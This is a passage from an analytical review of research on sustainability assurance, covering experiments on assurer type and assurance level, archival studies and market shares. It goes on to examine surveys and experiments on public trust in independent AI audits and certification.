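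The participants were 87 MBA and doctoral business students at a large public university. They read about GreenFuture Technologies Egypt, a fictitious renewable energy company, and its record on matters such as jobs, local purchasing and research spending. For 43 students, the report had been assured by an audit firm, and for the other 44, by a non-audit firm. Every student rated the company twice, first after reading a limited assurance report and then after reading a reasonable assurance report. The six questions covered the company's sustainability performance, the student's willingness to rely on the information, and judgments about the company's shares.

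The type of assurer made no statistically significant difference under limited assurance (p = 0.455) or reasonable assurance (p = 0.804). If the type of assurer had no effect on the students, differences at least this large would still occur about 46% of the time under limited assurance and 80% of the time under reasonable assurance.

The level of assurance did affect ratings, which were higher with reasonable than with limited assurance in both the audit firm group (p = 0.002) and the non-audit firm group (p = 0.046). In the audit firm group, average willingness to rely on the information was 7.56 with reasonable assurance and 6.04 with limited assurance. Reasonable assurance from a non-audit firm also produced higher ratings than limited assurance from an audit firm (p = 0.011). The researchers rely mainly on this last comparison to argue that the level of assurance matters more than the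 assurer's name.

Several features of the experiment favoured that conclusion. The researchers excluded 39 students, or 45% of the total, because they had not correctly identified the level of assurance. The 48 who remained, 25 in the audit firm group and 23 in the other, had therefore all noticed the level. All the students had also read definitions of the levels before they began. The paper describes no similar check on whether they had noticed the type of assurer. Some of the 48 may have paid no attention to it, in which case the result is weak evidence of what they think of audit firms.

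The order of the reports is an even bigger problem. The Egyptian researchers say they showed everyone the limited assurance report first to minimise order effects, but a fixed order makes these effects impossible to separate from the effect of the assurance level. Students might rate a company more highly the second time because they are more familiar with it, or because they guess what the researchers expect when a stronger assurance report follows a weaker one. The usual remedy is to show half the participants the reasonable assurance report first.

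The diagonal comparison has the same flaw because it compares one group's first ratings with the other group's second ratings. If answering the questions a second time raised all scores, the non-audit firm would have benefited from that as well as from the higher level of assurance. No student rated reasonable assurance first, so the data cannot show how large the effect of answering a second time was.

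Even taken at face value, the diagonal result holds for only three of the six questions. The difference was significant for perceived sustainability performance, willingness to rely on the information, and the valuation of the shares. It was not significant for the likelihood of investing (p = 0.485) or for expectations about the share price (p = 0.511). The sixth question, which the researchers call a measure of decision confidence, asked whether students relied on the information in the sustainability report to make their investment decision. The difference was not significant here either (p = 0.116), although this question is very similar to the one about willingness to rely on the information.

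The researchers tested for an interaction between the type of assurer and the level of assurance, and it was not significant. The paper still suggests that investors trust reasonable assurance more when it comes from an audit firm, because the effect of the level had a smaller p-value in that group (0.002 against 0.046). But comparing two p-values does not test whether the two effects differ.

### What groups of 24 can detect

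The researchers admit that their small sample makes subtle effects of the assurer hard to detect, though the smallest effect it could reliably detect can be roughly estimated.

Statisticians often express the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations and call it d, which is different from the earlier d for an assurer's chance of discovering a false claim. The average member of the higher group scores above about 58% of the lower group when d is 0.2, and above about 79% when d is 0.8.

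Suppose there are n people in each group. Because of chance, the measured difference has a standard error of √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% threshold, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 to reach the threshold plus 0.84 to clear it four times out of five. So d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which rearranges to:

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

| True difference (d) | People needed in each group | Chance that groups of 24 detect it |
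|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 390 | About 10% |
| 0.5 | About 63 | About 40% |
| 0.8 | About 25 | About 80% |

With groups of 25 and 23 students, the Egyptian experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 or more between assurers. If audit firms had a true advantage of 0.2, about nine in ten experiments of this size would fail to detect it.

The comparison of levels was much more sensitive because each student rated both, so differences in how generously students score largely cancel out. Assuming a correlation of 0.7 between a student's two ratings, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between levels of about 0.3 with its 48 students. The Egyptian experiment was therefore more than twice as sensitive to the level as to the assurer, which makes it a poor test of which matters more.

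Converted to standard deviations, its test results on assurers put the non-audit firm about 0.2 ahead under limited assurance and the audit firm less than 0.1 ahead under reasonable assurance. The margin of error is almost 0.6 in each direction. The data are therefore consistent with an advantage of half a standard deviation for the audit firm under reasonable assurance, or a similar advantage for the non-audit firm under limited assurance, but they rule out an advantage of a full standard deviation for the audit firm.

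Quick and Inwinkl found a difference of about one standard deviation in how much German bank directors relied on the reports. This need not contradict the other experiment, because the German estimate comes from groups of about the same size and its margin of error runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 standard deviations. In groups of 24, a difference has to reach almost 0.6 standard deviations to be significant, so small experiments that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. The true German figure is therefore probably towards the lower end of the range.

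Both experiments are only just compatible with a true advantage of around 0.4 for the accounting firm. But the true advantage may differ between them, because experienced bankers compared a Big Four firm with an inspection body they only moderately trusted, while Egyptian students compared an "audit firm" with a "non-audit firm".

They also give opposite answers on whether a higher level of assurance can make up for a less prestigious assurer. In Germany, limited assurance (the lower level) from the Big Four firm scored higher on every measure than reasonable assurance from the technical control board. Each group had only about 13 people, and the gap in reliance (5.00 against 4.62) could easily be due to chance. But each German director saw only one version, so the order of the reports could not have affected the result. If the pattern is real, a company could be believed more after paying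 a famous firm for limited assurance than after paying a less famous one for reasonable assurance.

### How readers interpret the two levels

A reader who knows what limited assurance involves should trust it considerably less than reasonable assurance. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) compared investors with auditors to test whether investors do trust it less. They recruited 117 MBA students to act as investors and 110 auditors from Big Four and other large national firms. The auditors had almost nine years' experience on average.

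All participants read the same disclosure about water use at a fictitious electronics manufacturer, followed by an auditor's report giving either limited or reasonable assurance. The limited assurance report stated that its scope was substantially narrower than that of a reasonable assurance engagement. The researchers then asked questions to check that participants had understood this, corrected those who answered wrongly, and had them try again. Finally, participants rated from 1 to 11 how confident they were that the disclosure was fairly stated, accurate and complete.

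| Average confidence | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students as investors | 6.49 | 7.38 | 0.89 |
| Auditors | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 |

The students distinguished between the levels, but only about half as much as the auditors did. With reasonable assurance, the two groups were almost equally confident, but with limited assurance, the students were significantly more confident (p = 0.040). Accounting researchers call such a difference an expectation gap. It appeared even though the students had read an explicit warning and answered questions about it, so it would probably be wider among people who skip the assurance report.

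The evidence that the gap depends on the level is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.042 suggests. Bhaskar and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction they predicted. The more common two-tailed test would give about 0.08.

The auditors' answers are also not necessarily correct. Auditors are a sensible benchmark because they know how much work each level of assurance involves, but they could be too pessimistic about limited assurance. Bhaskar and colleagues say they treat the answers as a description of what auditors believe, not as a standard of correctness.

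The students also seemed to judge the company's managers by the level of assurance they had chosen. Unlike the auditors, they found managers who had chosen reasonable assurance slightly more credible on sustainability, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.060). This inference makes some sense while the choice is voluntary, but the effect might disappear if the law set the level.

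The difference between levels was about 0.5 standard deviations for the students. An experiment with groups of 24 that showed each person only one level would have about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If the Egyptian researchers had compared levels this way, as they did assurers, they could easily have concluded that neither the level nor the assurer mattered.

Misunderstanding limited assurance matters because companies buy so much of it. Bhaskar and colleagues cite figures showing that 66% of the S&P 500 companies that published sustainability reports for 2023 had at least part of them assured. Fewer than 10% of reporting companies in the Russell 1000, a broader index of large American companies, chose reasonable assurance.

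Some readers trust a lower level of assurance more than a higher one. Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level*, tested 436 American non-professional investors, far more people than the other experiments used. Some saw the sustainability assurance in a separate report, and others saw it combined with the assurance on the financial statements. With separate reports, investors found the sustainability information more credible, and were willing to invest more, under limited assurance than under reasonable assurance, the higher level. In the combined format, the level made no difference.

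Dilla and colleagues think that even slight changes in wording could lead investors to believe that limited assurance is stronger than reasonable assurance. This is plausible. An assurer giving limited assurance says that "nothing has come to our attention", which may sound as if it searched everywhere and found no problems. And in everyday English, "reasonable" often means merely adequate.

The Egyptian paper summarises other experiments, which also produced mixed results. Vera-Muñoz and colleagues (2020) found that investors responded better to reasonable assurance. Hoang and Trotman (2021) found that reasonable assurance led investors to value the company more highly, but only if nobody had prompted them to assess its financial and non-financial performance separately. Sheldon and Jenkins (2020) found that, with some wordings, readers considered a report more believable under limited assurance.

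One possible explanation is that readers prefer reasonable assurance when they know what the terms mean. The Egyptian students had read definitions, and Bhaskar and colleagues had corrected their students' mistakes. The German bank directors received no such help but were unusually knowledgeable. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the level of assurance at 3.12 for limited assurance and 4.69 for reasonable assurance. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by teaching the terms to only some readers. If the explanation is right, experiments that teach the terms overstate how well ordinary readers understand them.

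In the experiment by Hodge and colleagues, students had greater confidence only when a top-tier accounting firm provided reasonable assurance. The Egyptian paper cites the experiment as evidence that audit firms may be more credible, and Bhaskar and colleagues cite it as evidence that investors prefer reasonable assurance, but Hodge and colleagues found neither as a general effect.

### Comparisons between two accounting firms

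Some experiments that vary the "type of assurance provider" compare one accounting firm with another. In *The Impact of Combating Bribery and Corruption Report Assurance*, Quick and Yalçin (2025) gave Turkish financial analysts a fictitious company's report on its efforts to prevent bribery. Some analysts saw a report assured by the company's own financial auditor, others saw one assured by a different Big Four firm, and another group saw one without assurance.

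The analysis covered 116 analysts. Assurance made them more favourable to the company, and reasonable assurance produced more positive views than limited assurance. Which firm provided the assurance made no significant difference.

Quick and Yalçin suggest that two effects on readers' preferences may have cancelled each other out. The company's own auditor already knows the business, which should help it discover a false claim. But the extra work also earns it more fees from the company, which could make it less willing to report what it finds.

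This experiment can help a company decide whether to hire its existing auditor, but it doesn't show whether readers prefer accountants to specialists, because both firms belonged to the same profession and followed the same rules. It tested the value of knowing the client, so it doesn't belong in a count of studies in which "assurer type" made no difference. The sample was also limited: if the five groups were about equal in size, each firm had around 46 analysts, enough to detect a difference of about 0.6 reliably but not a small one.

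### Results by study

In the experiments that compared accountants with other assurers and reported results, no group of readers significantly preferred a non-accountant to an accountant. The last three rows of the table cover experiments that did not compare professions.

| Experiment | Readers | Assurers compared | Effect of the assurer | Effect of the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge and colleagues | MBA students in Australia | Top-tier accounting firm and specialist consultant | None on average. The accounting firm did better under reasonable assurance | None on average |
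| Pflugrath and colleagues | Financial analysts in Australia, Britain and the US | Professional accountant and sustainability consultant | Accountants did better overall, because of the American analysts | Not part of the comparison |
| Quick and Inwinkl | 69 German bank directors, after 40 exclusions | Big Four firm and technical control board | The Big Four firm did much better (reliance 5.30 against 4.14, p = 0.002) | Reasonable did better (5.12 against 4.39, p = 0.020) |
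| The Egyptian experiment | 48 business students, after 39 exclusions | Audit firm and non-audit firm | None detected (p = 0.455 and 0.804), but only a large effect was likely to show | Reasonable did better, but everyone saw it second |
| Quick and Yalçin | 116 Turkish financial analysts | The company's own auditor and another Big Four firm | None detected | Reasonable did better |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | 117 MBA students and 110 auditors | Auditor only | Not tested | Reasonable did better, by 0.89 points among students and 1.72 among auditors |
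| Dilla and colleagues | 436 American non-professional investors | None | Not tested | Limited did better in separate reports. No difference in combined ones |

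## Whether accounting firms do better sustainability assurance

Readers may trust an accounting firm more than its competitors because they recognise its name. The firm deserves the extra trust only if it is better at finding and reporting false claims. Researchers can't redo thousands of engagements to see what each assurer missed, so they look for signs of good work in company reports and assurance statements. These archival studies cover real engagements and far more companies than any experiment, but most of the signs have more than one possible explanation.

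### Corrections to earlier reports

One trace that assurance can leave is a restatement, a change to a figure the company has already published. In 2015 the Swiss company Givaudan corrected its 2014 figures for energy, groundwater and several kinds of emissions because of mistakes in its data and calculations, and it credited EY's assurance work with finding them. Dell restated figures in 2018 because it had improved its methods for calculating emissions and hazardous waste. Researchers call corrections like Givaudan's error restatements and changes like Dell's non-error restatements.

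Both examples come from *Sustainability assurance's link to reporting quality* (Journal of Accountancy, 2019), in which Po-Chang Chen, Brian Ballou and two colleagues summarise their study of 2,339 sustainability reports from 42 countries. Accounting firms had assured 530 of the reports, other providers had assured 318, and 1,491 had no assurance. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of a restatement in two groups.

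| Comparison | Error restatements | Updates to definitions, scope or methods |
|---|---|---|
| Any assurance against none | 1.87 | 2.35 |
| Accounting firm against another assurer | 2.08 | 1.29 |

Error restatements are rare, so doubling the odds roughly doubles the chance of one, for example from 2% to 4%. Chen, Ballou and their colleagues conclude that accounting firms are better at detecting errors. They found no relationship between error restatements and assurance from other assurers.

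The comparison depends on very few cases. Companies restated 472 of the reports, but only about 57 of those restatements (12%) purely corrected errors, and some of those 57 reports had no assurer. The article also suggests how accounting firms could use the findings to win clients, and two of its four authors hold professorships named after EY and Deloitte.

A restatement is also an ambiguous sign of assurance quality, because the restatement rate depends on how often companies make errors as well as how often the assurer discovers them and how often discovered errors are reported and corrected. If 10% of one assurer's clients have errors and 40% of those errors lead to corrections, 4% of its clients will restate. An assurer half as effective would produce the same 4% if 20% of its clients had errors. And if the same assurer approved the original figure, the correction shows that it missed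 the error the first time.

Non-error restatements are even harder to interpret. Chen, Ballou and their colleagues count them as improvements, and many probably are, but a company could also change its method to get a more flattering result.

One finding does favour accounting firms. Errors became less likely to recur after these firms provided assurance, while other assurers seemed to have no such effect. If accounting firms merely had more careless clients, those clients would probably have kept making mistakes. However, the data came from only two surveys, in 2011 and 2013, which is a short time in which to see whether errors recur.

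Bentley-Goode, Simnett and colleagues (2024), in *Choice of Assurance Provider and Impact on Quality of Sustainability Reporting*, used data from 32 countries and found a similar result. Companies assured by accounting firms were more likely to correct errors from earlier periods and to change their metrics from the year before. Whether the accounting firm also audited the company's financial statements made little difference.

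Bentley-Goode and colleagues also examined how fully each report applied the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), a widely used sustainability reporting framework. Accountants and non-accountants were both associated with fuller application of the guidelines, and with increases in the level of application. They infer that non-accountants concentrate on how much a company discloses, while accountants also attend to quality. That inference depends on treating corrections and changed metrics as signs of quality.

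The two studies agree, but they probably examined many of the same reports, because Bentley-Goode and colleagues also drew on KPMG's surveys of 2011 and 2013. The second study is therefore more a check on the first team's analysis than a new test.

Both studies also put every assurer that isn't an accounting firm into one category. Alsahali and Malagueño, in *An Empirical Study of Sustainability Reporting Assurance*, point out that this mixes engineering firms with consultancies, which are generally smaller and more local. DNV GL, an engineering firm, works in more than 100 countries. In Alsahali and Malagueño's data on 12,783 companies from 1999 to 2017, engineering firms were gaining market share quickly and consultancies were losing it. An average over all non-accountants in 2011 and 2013 may therefore be a poor guide to how a large engineering firm compares with Deloitte today.

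### Depth, breadth and the choice of words

Other researchers study the assurance itself. Hummel, Schlick and Fifka (2019), in *The role of sustainability performance and accounting assurors in sustainability assurance engagements*, observe that the field has no common understanding of assurance quality or how to measure it. It is useful to distinguish the depth of the assurer's procedures from the breadth of its statement. An assurer could trace every emissions figure to a meter reading but ignore working conditions, or it could cover the whole report but conduct only a few interviews.

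Assurers often seem to trade off breadth of coverage against depth of work. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and two other accounting bodies track the reports of 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions. IFAC's *The State of Play* (2025) reports that in the 2023 data, nearly two-thirds of reasonable assurance covered only greenhouse gas figures, while nearly 70% of limited assurance covered social and governance figures. Limited assurance involves less checking, so a study that measured only breadth would tend to favour assurers who did less work on each figure.

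Depth is hard to measure from outside because researchers usually have to rely on the procedures an assurer chooses to describe. A firm with a detailed template can therefore look thorough. Alsahali and Malagueño report that Perego (2009) ranked statements from Big Four firms below those from non-accountants for the quality of their recommendations and opinions, and describe accounting firms as stronger on procedures and reporting format. But accountants' standards centre on a formal conclusion rather than advice, so a low score for recommendations may partly reflect those standards.

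IFAC's figures also show that accounting firms gave reasonable assurance, the more demanding level, less often than other providers did. In 2023, only 3% of accounting firms' sustainability assurance was reasonable and 97% was limited. Other providers gave reasonable assurance in 15% of their reports and limited assurance in 63%, and most of the rest carried an intermediate label, "moderate".

However, "reasonable assurance" may mean less when the assurer doesn't follow the accountants' standards. Only 38% of other providers' reports used ISAE 3000, compared with 92% of accounting firms' reports. Of the reports that used it, just 24% of those from other providers applied the accountants' code of ethics or an equally demanding one, compared with 98% of those from accounting firms. That means only about 9% of all other providers' reports met both standards. These figures come from IFAC, which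 represents accountants and is judging their competitors by rules that accountants wrote. But ISAE 3000 itself requires assurers to apply that code or an equally demanding one, so the gap is a real weakness.

Willingness to criticise the client would be the most direct sign that an assurer is independent. Of the 1,219 assurance reports IFAC examined for 2023, only four had a modified conclusion, meaning that the assurer qualified its approval or withheld it. All four came from the non-accountants, who issued 545 of the reports. If both groups were equally likely to modify a conclusion, the chance of all four coming from non-accountants would be about 4%.

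This might mean that accounting firms are more reluctant to embarrass a client, or that they are better at persuading clients to fix mistakes before publication, in which case good work should lead to a clean report. Four cases are too few to tell which explanation is right, but they show how rarely any assurer of sustainability reports publicly disagrees with the company paying it.

### What investors pay for

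Share prices show how investors respond when their own money is at stake. According to Alsahali and Malagueño, Clarkson and colleagues (2019) suggest that the capital market values sustainability assurance only when a Big Four firm provides it. If so, the benefit comes from those firms' names or resources rather than from the accounting profession as a whole, because smaller accounting firms follow the same standards. The experiment with German bank directors could not separate these explanations.

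But a higher share price is evidence that investors find the assurance credible, not that it is of higher quality. Investors may also value being able to sue the assurer, or may favor the kind of company that can afford a Big Four firm.

A scandal could be a sharper test, since an assurer's name should matter most when people have reason to doubt the company. Du and Wu (2019) studied misconduct events in Taiwan, and Alsahali and Malagueño cite their work as evidence that assurance increases confidence in sustainability reports. That claim is about assurance in general and doesn't establish whether an accounting firm's name protects a company better than an engineering firm's.

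### Companies choose their assurers

Outside experiments, companies choose their own assurers, so an apparent difference between assurers may be a difference between their clients. Researchers call this the selection problem, and it affects every archival result described here.

Companies that choose Big Four firms differ from those that choose other assurers. *Foreign Versus Domestic Institutional Investors*, by Alsahali, Malagueño and Marques, studied 1,927 companies between 2010 and 2017. Those with more foreign institutional ownership were more likely to choose a Big Four firm, while more domestic institutional ownership was associated with other types of assurer. The researchers had expected this because foreign investors know less about local firms and are more likely to recognise an international name. *Board attributes and companies' choice of sustainability assurance providers*,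 by the same team, found that companies whose boards monitored management more closely were also more likely to choose a Big Four firm.

A strict board could make the odds ratios in the restatement studies understate or overstate the true advantage of accounting firms. It would probably insist on good records, leaving the assurer fewer errors to find. It might also be more willing to admit mistakes, which would increase the number of corrections even if the assurer did nothing special.

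Researchers usually adjust for companies' reasons for choosing an assurer by comparing companies that are alike in size, industry, country and other recorded characteristics. Bentley-Goode and colleagues examined both what determines the choice of assurer and its consequences. They also cite entropy balancing, a method that weights companies so that the two groups of clients match on average. The published summary of Chen and Ballou's study describes no adjustment for why companies chose their assurers.

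These methods can only balance what researchers have measured, and the usual measurements don't explain the choice of assurer very well. Hay, Kend and colleagues' *Sustainability assurance and provider choice* (2023) combined results from earlier studies and found very little evidence for many of the expected links between a company's governance and its choice. But companies were more likely to use a higher-quality provider if they were in environmentally sensitive industries or in stakeholder-oriented countries, where people expect companies to serve more than their shareholders.

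Studies disagree even about how a company's country affects its choice. Alsahali and Malagueño explain that Simnett and colleagues (2009) also found that companies in stakeholder-oriented countries were more likely to choose accountants, but Kolk and Perego (2010) found that large accounting firms were the usual choice in shareholder-oriented countries. Since researchers disagree about why companies choose accounting firms, they are unlikely to have adjusted for all the reasons that matter.

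Following the same company as it changes assurer would remove many of these differences, and Alsahali and Malagueño found that such changes are common. But a company may change assurer at the same time as it overhauls its data, and the new assurer would then get credit for the overhaul. A law that forced companies to use a particular type of assurer would allow a better comparison, as long as the reporting rules didn't change at the same time.

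### Accounting firms' share of the market

Accounting firms issued 59% of the assurance reports in IFAC's latest data, which cover 2024 (*Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting*, 2026). The British and Turkish figures below come from FM magazine's *Global sustainability reporting standardisation improving, report finds*.

| Jurisdiction | Accounting firms' share, 2023 | Accounting firms' share, 2024 |
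|---|---|---|
| All 22 jurisdictions | 55% | 59% |
| Turkey | 54% | 95% |
| United Kingdom | 47% | 63% |
| United States | 28% | 32% |

Elsewhere, accounting firms issued 100% of the assurance reports in France in 2023, 97% in Germany, 89% in Australia, 41% in Japan and 6% in South Korea. Journal of Accountancy's *Standardization of sustainability reporting improves, but obstacles remain* notes that their share in the United States has risen a lot since 2019, when it was 11%.

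These percentages are shares of reports, not of companies. South Korean companies with assurance had an average of 2.5 reports each, because non-accountants often issue several on greenhouse gases alone. In Europe, accounting firms have begun to combine separate reports into one, which lowered their worldwide share in 2023 without losing them any clients, according to FM magazine's *More companies seek assurance on sustainability reporting, study shows*. In IFAC's data for that year, accounting firms worked for 629 of roughly 1,000 companies that had assurance, or about 63%, but issued 55% of the reports. The American increase in 2024 also came partly from other providers issuing fewer reports per company (Morrison, 2026, *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve*).

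A high share doesn't prove that people trust accountants, although the head of public accounting at AICPA and CIMA, two of the bodies behind the figures, called the growth "a good sign for capital markets and investors". Companies do the hiring, and they can have other reasons for their choice. When a company used an accounting firm in 2023, it chose its own financial auditor 76% of the time. This was especially common when the sustainability information appeared in the annual report, which the auditor was already examining. Companies buying assurance for the first time often start with a specialist in greenhouse gases, because those are the figures they want checked.

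Regulation can also change the market quickly. Turkey's rise from 54% to 95% came in the year it adopted international sustainability reporting standards, and Morrison reports that new mandatory requirements in Turkey and India drove much of that year's worldwide growth in assurance. Turkish investors' opinion of accountants is unlikely to have changed enough in one year to explain the rise.

Market shares also don't match the experiments on belief very well. Of the analysts Pflugrath and colleagues tested, only the Americans clearly preferred accountants, yet other assurers issue about two-thirds of American companies' assurance reports. In Australia, where analysts showed no such preference, accounting firms issue almost nine in ten.

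## What surveys and experiments show about trust in AI audits

In the sustainability experiments, people judged a specific report with a specific assurer's conclusion attached. Researchers have mostly asked simpler questions about AI, such as who should check it or how much people trust an institution. Hardly any studies measure whether people believe a claim after somebody has checked it.

One person can give different answers to all three. Someone might want the government to test AI models (a preference), think METR is more honest than the government (trust in an institution), and still doubt that a developer completed its required tests, even after either of them has confirmed that it did (belief in a checked claim).

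### Outside audits and self-audits

At the 2026 conference of the Midwest Political Science Association, researchers presented a survey experiment on AI audits with 3,002 participants. Some participants received extra information before answering (an informational treatment). Participants also judged invented examples whose features varied at random (a conjoint design), which lets researchers estimate how much each feature, such as the presence of an audit, affects their judgments.

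Participants rewarded companies for having audits, but they valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. This is good evidence that the public sees some value in outside checks. However, rewarding a company is closer to expressing a preference than to believing a checked claim. Participants may have believed what audited companies said about their AI, or they may just have thought that arranging an audit looks responsible. Bhaskar and colleagues found hints of the second effect in sustainability assurance, where students gave managers some credit for choosing a higher level of assurance.

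The experiment's abstract distinguishes only between self-audits and external audits, so it provides no evidence on whether people would value an accounting firm's audit more than a technical specialist's.

### British views on who should certify AI

A British experiment compared several kinds of outside checker. Blösser and Weihrauch (2023), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, recruited 404 people to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants watched a short video about AI and read that a certifier would test AI systems against international standards for fairness, accountability and transparency. They then considered eight uses of AI, in areas such as health and finance, and rated how far they would approve of the one type of certifier assigned to them.

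| Certifier | Participants | Average approval (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Government institution | 100 | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation (NGO) | 102 | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 100 | 4.19 |
| The company itself, by declaring that it meets the standard | 102 | 4.17 |

The government scored significantly higher than the commercial certifier (p = 0.033) and the company's own declaration (p = 0.023). No other two types differed significantly. The government's lead came from uses in health and public safety, while in finance and social services no type had a clear advantage. Blösser and Weihrauch chose Britain partly because its people have unusually low trust in their government, so the government might score higher in other countries.

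More surprisingly, participants approved of a commercial certifier no more than of a company vouching for itself. The researchers suspect that people did not really understand how the two processes differ. The data also don't rule out a real difference in approval, since the margin of error on this comparison is about half a point in each direction.

The experiment's design may have hidden the difference too. Each participant saw only one type of certifier, and people may only notice that a self-declaration lacks an outside check when they see it next to an alternative. In a pilot study, 302 people each rated all the types, and the ratings differed more. The pilot differed in other ways, but if this explanation is right, polls that list several possible checkers exaggerate how much the choice matters to someone reading a single report.

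Blösser and Weihrauch also grouped the four types of certifier into two, and found that non-profit certifiers received higher approval (4.63) than for-profit ones (4.18). This is weak evidence that a nonprofit like METR would be better received than Deloitte, because half of the for-profit group had rated companies that certified themselves and half of the non-profit group had rated the government. In the fairer comparison, between the NGO and the commercial third party, the NGO scored 0.28 points higher. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment had at best a one in four chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

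The pilot came closer to testing an accounting firm's name, because it gave KPMG as an example of a commercial third party. The researchers removed the examples from the main experiment because participants might have biases or associations with them. That was sensible for a study of general types, but a developer would want to know about those associations before hiring KPMG.

Participants gave their approval of a certifier, which is a preference. Nobody showed them a certified claim and asked whether it was true.

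Other studies also find support for a public role, but their results depend on what that role is. In a seven-country conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people preferred public oversight to private self-regulation, neither of which is the same as an independent auditor. By contrast, in a 2021 survey that Blösser and Weihrauch describe, KPMG and the University of Queensland asked 6,054 people in five countries whom they trusted to develop and govern AI. Universities and research bodies came first, while governments and commercial organisations came last. People may approve of a government checking AI even if they would not trust it to build AI.

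### American polls

Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI oversight, usually without naming any organisation that does it. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% of adults said independent experts should test the safety of AI systems before release, according to Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Fewer wanted the government (48%) or each company (37%) to do it.

These shares add up to 157%, so many respondents chose more than one answer. At least 20% wanted both independent experts and the government, and the overlap could be much larger. Brundage and colleagues cite polling to argue that Americans prefer independent expert evaluation to direct government testing. The Gallup figures show wider support for independent experts, but they don't show that people would choose private testers instead of public ones.

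Support is even higher when pollsters ask about outside review on its own. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 adults favoured requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) puts support at 91% among Democrats and 87% among Republicans. It is easy to agree with a safety measure when the question mentions no drawbacks or alternatives, so these figures are better evidence that the idea is popular than that people would rely on the results.

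Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 86% of respondents to a spring 2026 Fathom survey rated trust and verification as important "even if it slows innovation". Fathom added that condition to make agreement harder, but respondents could agree without having to accept slower innovation in practice.

Fathom also asked whom people trusted to govern AI. 71% trusted independent experts, compared with 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. Fathom concludes that third-party experts deserve "a meaningful seat in AI oversight", a conclusion it has an interest in because it helped draft the licensing bill. Gallup's similar figure of 72% is somewhat reassuring, although it measured a preference about testing rather than trust in institutions.

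The two polls differ on everybody else. Technology companies did better than federal agencies in Fathom's survey but worse than the government in Gallup's. One possible reason is that people think companies know enough to write sensible rules but shouldn't test their own products. If so, trust in a company or an agency depends heavily on the job it is given, and a good score for governing AI is weak evidence of how people would react to an assurance report.

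One question in Verasight's poll comes closer to measuring belief, because it concerned a particular model whose safety Anthropic and the US government were disputing. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% of respondents chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. If most people had no view on a public dispute between the government and a famous company, even fewer can have firm views about METR or Schellman. The question also offered no third party as an answer, so it measures trust only in the two sides of the dispute.

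The campaigning nonprofit Just Capital asked 1,000 adults who should monitor AI safety and found no consensus (*People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). The most popular answer, a federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, got only 23%. An industry coalition of AI leaders got 18% and an international board of industry experts 13%, while 20% were unsure. Respondents could pick only one answer, and the options did not include an independent auditor.

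People who use AI every day were more favourable to the industry. Of these users, 29% chose the industry coalition, and 18% chose an association of industry leaders under congressional oversight, compared with 11% of all adults. A developer's customers may therefore want a different overseer than the general public does. The full report is the better source for these figures, because a web summary, Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, wrongly presents the 23%, 18% and 13% as daily users' answers. Just Capital also sells companies a service that compares their disclosures with public expectations, so it benefits if companies worry about public trust.

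*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND Corporation survey of 2,000 adults conducted in March and April 2025. Asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 48% gave the highest possible rating. They were next asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. Running an AI system is a very different job from checking one, so the survey is less relevant to trust in AI audits than its subject suggests.

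The most common answer to that question was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion, though some respondents may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. Among those who chose an option, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership. This might be a faint sign that people like arrangements in which several parties watch each other, as they would in a joint team of accountants and technical specialists, but it is not evidence that they would believe such a team's report.

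### Who counts as an independent expert

The table lists the options each study gave people. None of the published descriptions distinguishes a large accounting firm from a specialist technical auditor.

| Study | What people judged | Type of measure | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment with 3,002 people | Companies with different audits | Preference | Self-audit, external audit |
| Blösser and Weihrauch | Approval of a certifier | Preference | Government, NGO, commercial third party, the company itself |
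| Vigers and Lall | Who should test AI systems | Preference | Independent experts, government, each company |
| Just Capital | Who should monitor AI safety | Preference | Federal agency, congressional committee, three bodies of industry leaders or experts |
| Fathom | Whom they trust to govern AI | Trust in an institution | Independent experts, technology companies, federal agencies, elected officials |
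| Verasight | Whom they trust to judge one model's safety | Trust in an institution | US government, Anthropic |
| Sargent and colleagues | Whom they trust to run advanced AI | Trust in an institution | US or foreign government, private firms, two kinds of partnership, no oversight |

"Independent experts" is the most popular answer wherever it appears, but every type of outside assurer could claim the label. One respondent might picture a university professor, another a METR researcher, and a third a Deloitte audit partner who has hired engineers. Gallup and Fathom both listed government separately, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that most respondents weren't thinking of a government institute.

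The average could hide large differences in support for different kinds of experts. Suppose half of Gallup's respondents pictured academics and half pictured accountants. The overall figure would be 72% if 90% of the first group and 54% of the second wanted their experts to run the tests, but also if 72% of each group did. A poll can't distinguish these cases unless it asks respondents which experts they had in mind.

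The phrase also implies qualities that an assurer has to prove. Calling someone an expert suggests that they will discover a false claim, and calling them independent suggests that they will report it. The words "government" and "company" suggest neither. If Gallup had asked about "a firm that the AI company chooses and pays", support would probably have been lower, even though that describes most accounting firms and many technical auditors.

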